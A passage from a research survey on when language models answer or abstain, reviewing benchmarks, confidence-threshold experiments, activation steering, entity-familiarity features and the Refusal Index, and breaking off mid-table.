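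*BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) comes closer to measuring answering and abstaining on the same scale. Its benchmark has 1,000 planning problems in Bangla, such as arranging appointments or dividing up supplies, and 256 of them have no solution. Many of the impossible ones fail narrowly, for example because they require 187 units when only 186 are available. Difficulty is measured by the number of constraints and facts a solver has to take into account, with up to 10 in the easy group and more than 20 in the hard one. This number is related to the number of reasoning steps but not identical to it.

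| Model | Correct plans, easy | Correct plans, hard | Impossible tasks detected, easy | Impossible tasks detected, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 92% | 60% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 37% | 7% | 54% | 67% |

GPT-6 Luna's plan accuracy also fell, from 96% to 69%. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol detected 100% of the impossible tasks in the easy group and 99% in the hard group. It also made correct plans for 98% of all solvable tasks, so most of the test was too easy to reach its limit.

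Detecting an impossible task may be easier than planning because one violated constraint is enough, whereas a plan has to satisfy all of them. This ability doesn't extend to recognizing when a solvable problem is beyond the model. When GPT-6 Luna failed on a solvable problem, it gave a wrong plan about six times as often as it called the problem impossible. Masud and colleagues label calling a solvable problem impossible "abstention", but it is a false claim about the problem. The answer format gave the model no way to say that a plan might exist but that it couldn't find one.

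The results for Qwen without reasoning also show that a high detection rate can be misleading. The model labeled 47% of all problems impossible, nearly twice the true share, including 41% of the solvable ones. Reasoning cut this false rejection rate to 2%.

### Stopping partway through

A model that reasons in writing could abstain when its reasoning fails to reach a solution. Guan and colleagues trained Qwen models to do this, awarding 1 point for a correct solution, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. This is the scoring rule described earlier, with a penalty of 1. With this rule alone, the share of Countdown puzzles that the 8-billion-parameter model declined fell from 14% to 0.5%. They attribute this to the model seldom declining during training, which gives it too few chances to learn that declining scores higher than failing. They therefore made a second example from each failed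 attempt, keeping the reasoning but replacing the final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried.

With these examples, the model's guess rate on Countdown fell from 66% to 7%, while its accuracy stayed at about 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct solutions, raised the guess rate to 99%. On Sudoku, which was not part of the training, the new method lowered the guess rate from 89% to 43% and barely changed accuracy.

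Countdown is a favorable case for abstention because a model can check a solution by evaluating the expression and comparing the result with the target. If nothing it tries works, it can abstain. Adding up a long list of numbers or recalling a birth year offers no such simple check.

Other methods use an external rule to stop the model. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases of doubt in the written reasoning, such as "impossible to determine". One of their rules limits the density of these phrases, and it sets the limit using only solvable problems. It measures the density every 250 tokens and records the highest value for each problem. With 199 problems and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 190th-lowest of these values. The chance of mistakenly stopping a new solvable problem from the same source is then at most 5%.

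*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) instead applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity during reasoning to predict whether the question has an answer. Both methods are designed to detect defective questions. A hard but solvable problem may also produce many expressions of doubt, and whether the model should stop there depends on whether it was about to succeed. Xie's guarantee would not cover such a problem if the limit was set using easier ones.

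Whether more reasoning helps a model judge when to abstain depends on what the model can work out by reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse. On the planning problems, reasoning improved both the plans and the detection of impossible tasks, because a model can tell whether a task is possible by checking the constraints. In Guan's tests, wrong attempts at puzzles beyond the model were two to three times as long as the replies that declined. Long reasoning can therefore be a sign that an attempt is failing, but this comparison does not show that the length caused the failure. These results all concern decisions to answer or abstain, and do not show whether a model's stated confidence became better calibrated.

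### Abstention along a chain of deductions

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, come closest to testing models with and without an option to abstain across different numbers of reasoning steps. They used 500 logic problems that need between 1 and 20 deductions. Each problem states some facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. The models answered once with only those two options and once with "Unknown" as a third. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

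| Model | Correct when forced | Correct with "Unknown" allowed | Chose "Unknown" | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 53% | 42% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77% | 54% | 39% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 23% | 69% | 76% |

All three models chose "Unknown" more often as the number of steps grew, but the relationship was modest, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.36. Even on problems with one to three steps, the rate of "Unknown" answers could exceed 20%. When forced to answer the problems they had declined, in this set and a second one, the models got 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so Ling and colleagues estimate that the models knew the answers to about a third of the declined problems.

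They conclude that the extra option inflates abstention. After a correction for guessing, however, the overall abstention rate looks about right. If a model either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right, a forced accuracy of 78% means that DeepSeek knew about 57% of the answers, and it answered 58% of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano knew about 24% and answered 31%. Both models abstained about as often as they should have, or slightly less, but partly on the wrong problems.

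An answer of "Unknown" is also hard to interpret. When Ling and colleagues asked why the models had chosen it, the models' explanations cited the problem in at least 95% of cases and seldom their own ability. The mistake is understandable, because a failed search for a 15-step proof looks much like a search for a proof that doesn't exist. On problems that the stated facts did not settle, the models chose "Unknown" 85% of the time.

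None of these experiments has located an answer boundary along reasoning depth and compared it with the knowledge boundary. Ling's analysis of depth covers abstention but not forced accuracy, and most of the puzzle studies measured accuracy without inviting the models to abstain. Zhou and colleagues' addition and anagram tasks bear on whether abstention rises where accuracy falls, and they use scales related to reasoning depth. In the available Countdown results, accuracy falls well before abstention becomes common. On the logic problems, the fall in accuracy and the rise in abstention may occur closer together, but some abstentions begin at depths of only one to three steps.

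## From internal confidence to the decision to answer

A model has no access to page views or document counts when it answers or abstains. If it abstains more often on harder questions, some internal signal must vary with their difficulty. In a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether that signal is the model's confidence.

### Measuring confidence before the choice

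Kumaran and colleagues measured the models' confidence before letting them abstain, because confidence measured while a model is choosing whether to answer could simply reflect that choice. In phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B each answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options and no way to abstain. Another language model had written the three wrong options for each question, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated.

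The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were overconfident, so they divided the scores used to compute them by 4.1, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They corrected the other models in the same way. Separately, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

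Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o had been right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to choose, but now it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. It was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered, only about five points higher than before. If it gave the same answers to those questions in both phases, it had originally been right on about 60% of the questions it later declined, though some of those answers would have been lucky guesses.

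### A very gradual switch

Kumaran and colleagues modeled the probability of abstaining with the logistic function L:

Pr(abstain) = L(β₀ + β_C · C + β_D · D)

Confidence is the phase 1 value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Difficulty is measured by the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a high share means an easy question. For GPT-4o, confidence alone predicted abstention far better than difficulty alone, and difficulty added almost nothing once the statistical model included confidence. When the researchers also included measures of the question's wording and of how much relevant text Wikipedia offers, and put all the measures on a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of difficulty.

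The fit with confidence alone is L(2.746 − 4.871C). The researchers call 1/4.871 = 0.205, or 20.5 percentage points of confidence, the policy temperature. It plays the same role as the scale s′ of an abstention curve, so the transition from almost always abstaining to almost always answering is 4.39 × 20.5, or 90 points, wide. That is wider than the 75-point range of confidence on a four-option question, where the chosen option always has a probability of at least 25%.

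The confidence at which GPT-4o abstained half the time is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues put this half-way point at about 77%, using a fit that includes difficulty. But the coefficients they print for confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or 56%, and the effect of difficulty is too small to explain the gap. The true value is probably in between, because GPT-4o's average confidence was within four points of its 64% accuracy and it abstained on slightly more than half the questions. If the half-way point is 77%, the curve implies that GPT-4o would still abstain on about a quarter of the questions on which it was completely confident.

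The other models switched just as gradually, but at different points. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted slopes.

| Model | Correct when forced | Abstained | Half-way confidence | Width, in points of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 74% | 80 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 44% | 68% | 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% | 79 |

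Under the scoring rule that subtracts λ for each error, DeepSeek's half-way point would be right if λ were about 2.9, and Gemma's if λ were about 0.6. These implied penalties differ nearly fivefold, although both models received the same prompt and neither was told the penalty for an error.

GPT-4o always gave its most probable reply in this experiment, so the temperature comes from pooling questions that the model treated differently even when its confidence was the same. If each question has its own confidence threshold at which the model switches abruptly between abstaining and answering, those thresholds must have a standard deviation of about 37 points (1.81 × 20.5), compared with only about 19 for confidence itself. Confidence was the best single predictor of the decision, but all other factors combined had a larger effect.

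Among other things, it left out changes between the phases. Adding a fifth option alters the probabilities of the original four, and GPT-4o's first choice remained the most probable of those four on only 82% of the questions. For DeepSeek, the correlation between confidence in the two phases was 0.52 on the questions it answered and 0.30 on those it declined. Measuring confidence closer to the decision would show a narrower transition, but it would also come closer to measuring the decision itself.

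The switch was even less visible along a scale of difficulty. The difficulty-only fits imply that Qwen's abstention rate fell from 56% on questions that GPT-4o never got right to 37% on questions it always got right. DeepSeek's fell from 90% to 76% and Gemma's from 44% to 19%, so neither of these two models has an answer boundary on this scale. The slopes are shallow partly because a question that is hard for GPT-4o may not be hard for another model. Gemma's success rates over 20 runs had a correlation of only 0.44 with GPT-4o's.

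### Turning confidence up and down

Confidence and abstention could be related only because both depend on something else. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 3 27B, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity while it processes a question. They chose 50 questions that Gemma answered correctly. On 25 of them, it gave its answer a much higher probability than the abstention option, and on the other 25, only a slightly higher one. They took the difference between the two groups' average activity as a "high-confidence" pattern. Because all 50 answers were correct, the pattern could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

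Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. When the researchers subtracted the pattern at full strength, it abstained on 66.5%, and when they added it at full strength, on 7.0%. Accuracy among its answers fell from 59.2% with full subtraction to 53.7% with full addition. Per hundred questions, Gemma therefore gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones, so only about half of the extra answers were correct.

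In a mediation analysis, shifts in probability from the abstention option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect of steering. Changes in the rule that converts confidence into a decision accounted for another 26%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the rule largely unchanged.

This conclusion follows partly from the definitions of the quantities. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option, abstention, had a higher probability than each of the other four. Moving probability from the fifth option to the others is therefore almost the same as switching from abstaining to answering. The steering pattern may also contain a direct tendency to abstain, because the two groups of questions differed in the probability of the abstention option (12% and 27%) as well as in the probability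 of the answer. The experiment does show that a small internal change can control abstention, since the added pattern never exceeded about 6% of the typical size of activity at that layer.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt told each model to judge its chance of being right without writing it down, and to answer only if that chance was above a stated threshold. Otherwise it was to choose the fifth option, which now meant asking a better-informed model for help. The threshold T ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which a question with confidence C had an even chance of an abstention was approximately

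T₅₀ = 1.80C − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction perfectly, the required confidence at which it abstained half the time (T₅₀) would equal its own confidence (C). When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time if the prompt required it to be only about 46% sure. It was also too sensitive to its own confidence, since each additional point raised T₅₀ by 1.8 points instead of 1. At the same 80% confidence, T₅₀ was 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction on average.

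GPT-4o's policy temperature along the threshold was 31 points, which gives a width of 136 points, more than the whole confidence scale. On a question with 80% confidence, raising the threshold from 0% to 100% would increase the predicted abstention rate from 18% to 85%. A model that followed the threshold exactly would switch from never abstaining to always abstaining at a single threshold. If the threshold stays fixed and confidence varies instead, the width is about 76 points, compared with 90 points in phase 2.

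DeepSeek's average position was nearly right, but its transition was the most gradual, with a width of 173 points. Gemma's was the narrowest, at 73 points, but Gemma had the advantage of a prompt chosen for it. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma rarely abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

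These models responded more clearly to stated thresholds than the frontier models that Wang and colleagues tested did to stated penalties for wrong answers. A threshold is easier to apply, because a model given a penalty must first work out how confident it must be to answer. On GPQA and HLE, two sets of very difficult academic questions, the frontier models' average scores became sharply negative as the penalty rose, while always abstaining would have scored zero.

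### What a model says about its confidence

The confidence ratings in words were worse than the output probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities. Yet Kumaran and colleagues found that the ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probabilities. The decision to answer therefore depends partly on a self-assessment that is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

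Kumaran (2026) examined this self-assessment more closely in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a second decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The test covered four models without written reasoning, including GPT-4o and the newer Gemma 4 31B, on SimpleQA and on a harder set of academic questions called MMLU-Pro.

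Confidence ratings in words predicted the second decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set. Output probabilities showed little or no such difference in most combinations. The difference in ratings also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b.

The ratings could predict abstention better than correctness even if they were genuine but noisy estimates of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating is low, the rating will predict abstention well, however poorly it estimates correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the output probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but had almost no relation to whether it was right. Kumaran concludes that the ratings mainly reflect the model's readiness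 to stand by an answer.

Models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every case, but the difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points. Their overall abstention rates on SimpleQA ranged from 9% to 72%, although their accuracy without abstention ranged only from 54% to 65%. The models therefore differed far more in their general willingness to answer than in their knowledge.

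In Gemma models, internal activity also distinguishes readiness to answer from correctness. Kumaran could predict the later decision from activity recorded just after the answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, and the patterns for the decision and for correctness were nearly unrelated. In the earlier study, activity recorded just before the answer predicted abstention well beyond what the two confidence measures together explained, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the unexplained part. Kumaran and colleagues could not identify the source of this extra information, but they ruled out hidden knowledge of the right answer, because the component that predicted correctness predicted the remaining abstentions no better than chance.

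*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found two signals in Llama 3.2 3B. A simple classifier could predict from internal activity whether the model would abstain, and another could predict whether an attempted answer was right. For Qwen3, however, a single abstention signal could explain the results.

### What multiple choice leaves out

The multiple-choice format limits how far these results apply to ordinary questions. A model can become confident by eliminating three of the four answers, without recalling the correct one. The format also lists abstention as a fifth option, so a model can abstain as easily as it can answer, by writing "5".

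The cautious phase 2 prompt warned of questions without a correct option, so a model may have chosen the fifth option because it rejected the others, rather than because it was uncertain which was correct. The half-way points were measured under that warning and would probably be lower with a neutral prompt.

The analysis leaves out Llama 3.1 70B, which seldom abstained, so the finding that confidence guides abstention might not hold for models that almost never abstain when invited to. All of the tested models were also at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026 and wrote no reasoning before answering. The follow-up study reduces this last concern, but it tested a decision about an answer the model had already given.

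### Recognizing a name

For open questions about people, places and works, whether a model recognizes the name can be a useful warning sign before it has any candidate answer. Ferrando and colleagues found signals for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components, most of them inactive at any moment. They called a basketball player, film, city or song "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong.

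The same components worked for all four types of entity. The "unknown" component responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men", while the "known" component responded to the correct names. The best components were in the middle layers, so the signal appears while the model is still processing the question, before it produces any of the answer.

The components also affected recall. Strengthening the "unknown" one made later layers attend less to the entity's name, and attending to the name is how those layers normally retrieve facts about the entity. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, so its answers poorly reflected its internal signal of unfamiliarity.

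Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. A group of "can't answer" features, components like those in Gemma, becomes active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When features for known entities and known answers suppress it, the model answers.

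In this account, therefore, Claude abstains by default and answers only when recognition overrides that default. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave replies suggesting doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

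The mechanism can misfire when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The features for known entities were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher who co-wrote the study.

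This kind of error could put the two boundaries at different points on a popularity scale. If name recognition determines whether a model answers, its answer boundary will be at the same point for birth years and doctoral advisors, even if it knows the advisors only of much more famous people. Comparing the answer boundaries for several kinds of fact about the same people would test this.

### Do models rely on these signals?

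Forcing a component to an extreme value can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally use that component to produce that behavior. Ferrando and colleagues added a pattern about twice as large as the total activity normally present at that point in the network. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues describe the circuit as only a partial explanation and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

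Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the Gemma components at normal strength. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, then copied a component's value from one question of each pair into the other. If the component normally controls abstention, copying its value from a question about an unknown player into one about a famous player should make the model abstain about as often as it does for the unknown player. They reproduced the strong effect of extreme values, but copying normal values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. The same procedure detected an effect for a different refusal signal, so the test could detect one.

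Che and Li also tried a broader signal, the average difference in activity between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the "unknown" value into questions about known entities strongly increased abstention, but copying the "known" value into questions about unknown entities had little effect. In Gemma 2, copying the "known" value had more effect than copying the "unknown" value. Neither model behaves as if a single switch controlled whether it answers or abstains.

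The evidence that models represent familiarity is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular component causes abstention. This objection applies less to the confidence steering in Gemma 3 because it made a far smaller change to the model's activity, although Kumaran and colleagues did not check whether the resulting activity stayed within its normal range.

A model can also have a warning signal and still answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered. They found a component that, before the model wrote its first word, separated its errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same component responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

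### Errors built on real associations

Some errors leave almost no sign in a model's internal states. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago instead of Honolulu, because its training text connects Obama with Chicago in many true sentences. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls this an associated hallucination, in which the model retrieves a real fact about the person but not the one requested.

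To find these errors, the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as associated if blocking changed the predicted answer at least as much as it did, on average, for correct answers. They counted the other errors as unassociated, because the model had relied little on the name and had mostly produced a generic guess. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

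The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers also fall below the average for correct answers. It also guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in their reliance on the name. But the two were also alike on measurements that weren't used in the sorting. Both had similarly strong internal representations of the subject and concentrated output probabilities, while unassociated errors had weaker representations and spread their probability over many answers.

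The mix of outcomes changed with the subject's monthly page views.

| Outcome | Least popular group | Most popular group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. Models make fewer errors overall on popular subjects, but in a larger share of those errors, the model's internal states resemble those it has when it knows the answer.

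The model's confidence does little to help detect associated errors. The probability it gave to its answer separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but for associated errors the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.93 for unassociated errors and only 0.69 for associated ones. After being taught to decline, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

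These results limit what abstention based on recall could achieve. Suppose the model declined every question that would lead to an unassociated error and answered all the others. In the most popular group, it would give 52 correct answers and 14 wrong ones per hundred questions, so 21% of its answers would be wrong. In the least popular group, it would give about five correct answers and one wrong one, so the error rate would be about 17%, though rounding makes this figure imprecise. Its abstention rate would rise from 34% to 94% as subjects became more obscure, while its answers would remain about equally reliable.

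Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar pattern in Bang and colleagues' test. It abstained more on obscure subjects, and its error rate when answering stayed near 27%. A model would behave this way if it answered whenever it recalled something about the subject, right or wrong. This explanation is a guess, because the test did not examine the model's internal activity. The prompts that produced the associated errors also did not invite Llama 3 8B to abstain, and telling it to check whether a recalled fact answers the question might have prevented some of those errors.

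## Does abstention rise where accuracy falls?

A model that is less confident on harder questions should abstain on them more often, but perhaps not often enough to avoid the errors. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether abstention rises with difficulty, using questions graded by difficulty, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*.

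### Thirty-two models and five tasks

The test covered ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve open BLOOM models, all from 2020 to 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and transformed text, for example by putting a list in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 natural wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million replies.

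Every task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. To make the tasks comparable, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about how hard the questions looked. They used the answers to convert each measure into the percentage of average people expected to fail. A three-letter anagram scored 18 on this scale, and a 16-letter one scored 97. They then divided each task's questions into 30 equal groups and counted the correct, incorrect and "avoidant" replies in each.

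Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but avoidance mostly did not increase. The last three GPT models avoided hard anagrams, city questions and science questions slightly more often than easy ones, as did a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases avoidance rose at first and then leveled off. Avoidance rarely grew faster than the share of wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had no safe range of difficulty. They made mistakes even on the easiest questions and did not reliably decline the hardest. GPT-4 came closest to having a safe range on the science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. In a second survey, people judged whether the models' replies were correct and often accepted wrong ones. They caught most errors only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

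Avoidance includes not only abstention but also ethical refusals and replies that simply fail to answer. The oldest models avoided questions mainly by producing text that was not an answer, so their flat curves are little evidence of whether they could distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't. The chat models' avoidant replies were more often admissions of ignorance, but GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Accuracy did fall along the same scale, so the choice of scale does not explain the result.

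### Newer models

In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On tasks from the hardest 1%, the models gave wrong answers instead of declining, and the two o1 models often reasoned for 50 to 140 seconds first. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples to show that the problem persisted, so the examples do not indicate how common it was.

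Other models abstain more on harder questions. Llama 3.1 405B did so across Bang and colleagues' ten groups of Wikipedia questions, and three newer models did so on Ling and colleagues' logic problems. *REIN* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reflect on a draft answer and then either answer or say "I don't know". On competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, its abstention rate was 3% at the easiest level, then 9%, 15%, 22% and 32% as difficulty increased. On school mathematics problems, the rate rose from 2% on two-step problems to 15% on those with five or more steps.

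The steady rise in abstention cannot alone confirm that the model is aware of its knowledge boundary, although *REIN* presents it as confirmation. The rise has to be compared with the fall in accuracy. If the model would get 60% of the hardest problems wrong, declining 32% of them would still leave at least 28% answered wrongly. The model also has no answer boundary on any of these scales, because it abstained on fewer than half the problems at every level.

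*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes a plan to create the safe range that the 2024 test did not find. A rule outside the model would replace every answer below a confidence threshold with "I don't know", and the researchers would judge each threshold by how hard the affected questions are. A threshold that removes errors only on hard questions may improve average accuracy, but users would still meet unexpected errors on easy ones.

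### The Refusal Index

A rising abstention curve shows that a model declines more questions as they get harder, but not whether those are the questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index measures how closely abstention tracks wrong answers. It is Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings of the questions in a test, one by the probability that the model abstains and the other by the probability that it answers wrongly when forced to answer. The index is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

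Two ordinary test runs show only whether the model abstained on each question and whether its forced answer was wrong, which is not enough to determine these probabilities. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to abstain and one for the question's difficulty. The model abstains if the first score is above a cut-off τ_R, and its forced answer is wrong if the second is above a cut-off τ_W. Both scores follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is ρ.

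The observed rates determine the cut-offs. If the model abstains on a share r of the questions and would get a share μ wrong when forced, then

τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r) and τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call this construction a Gaussian copula. It assumes a normal pattern for how the two quantities vary together, but lets each quantity on its own have any distribution.

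Each value of ρ predicts how many questions the model will decline and would get wrong, decline but would get right, answer wrongly, and answer correctly. The computer finds the ρ that makes the observed counts most probable, and converts it into the index:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

The calculation is simple when both rates are one half. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions, would get 50 wrong if forced, and 40 questions belong to both groups. Both cut-offs are then zero, and the share of questions above both is

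1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Setting this to 0.40 gives arcsin(ρ) = 0.3π, so ρ is 0.81 and the index is about 0.80. The index would be 0 if the model declined questions at random, with about 25 in both groups, and 1 if it declined exactly the 50 it would get wrong.

### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The table shows ten of them on SimpleQA.

| Model | Abstained | Correct, of all questions | Correct when answering | Refusal Index |
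|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 9% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 74% | 5% | 20% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 16% | 32% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36% | 38% | 59% | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79% | 6% | 31% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 19% | 32% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 34% | 36% | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 71% | 5% | 17% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 8% | 14% | 0.12 |

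No model scored close to 1 on the index. The share of correct answers explained only about 24% of the variation in scores, and Pan and colleagues found no strong link with model size. Qwen3 32B scored 0.34 both with and without written reasoning.

Pan and colleagues call the model's family the best predictor. The Claude models and most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. But apart from Qwen, no family had more than two models in the test. Scores also varied within families. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than twice as high as Flash-Lite, and GLM-4.5 scored twice as high as its smaller version.

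The index varied much less than the other measures across the four prompts, which ranged from bold to cautious. For five models, the standard deviation divided by the mean averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.39 for the abstention rate and 0.19 for accuracy on answered questions. Gemma 3 12B's index was less stable, at 0.23. Its published index of 0.25 also lies outside its published error margin of −0.07 to 0.19, so that score is too unreliable to use.

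Pan and colleagues used four datasets besides SimpleQA, one of Wikipedia questions in the style of Bang and colleagues and three that supply altered documents. Five models averaged 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.56 when a document supported a false statement. The average fell to 0.24 when the documents contradicted one another and to 0.32 when they lacked the answer. Those last two sets have no correct answers, so the researchers mixed them with an equal number of Wikipedia questions. The lower scores therefore partly reflect how well models tell a defective document from an ordinary question. Mistral Large was an exception, scoring 0.52 when the answer was missing and 0.50 on the Wikipedia questions alone.

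### What the index assumes

The Gaussian copula fitted the data better on average than three alternatives. This is weak support for it, because once the two overall rates are fixed, each test leaves only one number to fit, and many copulas can match a single number. The prompts provide better support, because the estimated index would probably change more as the abstention rate rises if the hidden scores had a very different joint pattern.

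The estimate also assumes that the hidden scores fully determine each reply, although a model may answer a question in one run and decline it in the next. Suppose a model's chance of abstaining on each question equals its chance of being wrong, and these chances are spread evenly from 40% to 60%. Ranking the questions by either chance gives the same order, so the true index is 1. But each reply is nearly a coin flip, so only about 25.3% of the questions will be both declined and wrong, and the estimated index will be about 0.02.

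Real models are less extreme, because they usually either know a fact or don't, but Moon found that many decisions to abstain vary between replies, which would lower the estimates. The ranking of models seems little affected, since the index had a correlation of 0.85 with a measure based on 100 replies per question.

The score also depends on the choice of questions. A model that abstains based only on how obscure a name looks would score well on a test that ranges from celebrities to unknown people, but poorly on one where everyone is about equally obscure. SimpleQA contains mainly hard questions, so the same model might score higher on a test with a wider range of difficulty.

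Even an exact index would not show whether the answer boundary is in the right place. The table shows three cut-offs for the model from the symmetric example, which would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it had to answer them all. The index is 0.80 in every row. The score adds 1 point for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one.

| Abstentions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score |
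|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The middle row scores best with this penalty, but only the last row would score above zero if each wrong answer lost 9 points. So a model can order the questions well but start abstaining at the wrong point, or abstain at a reasonable rate but on the wrong questions.

### Rating difficulty before answering

Asking a model how hard questions look directly tests whether it can rank them by difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked each of 38 models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate microeconomics problems from 1 to 10. The models did this in a separate request, without solving the problems. The table groups the ratings into quarters, pooled over all models.

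| Model's rating | Correct | Correct with an irrelevant passage added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 49% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 53% |
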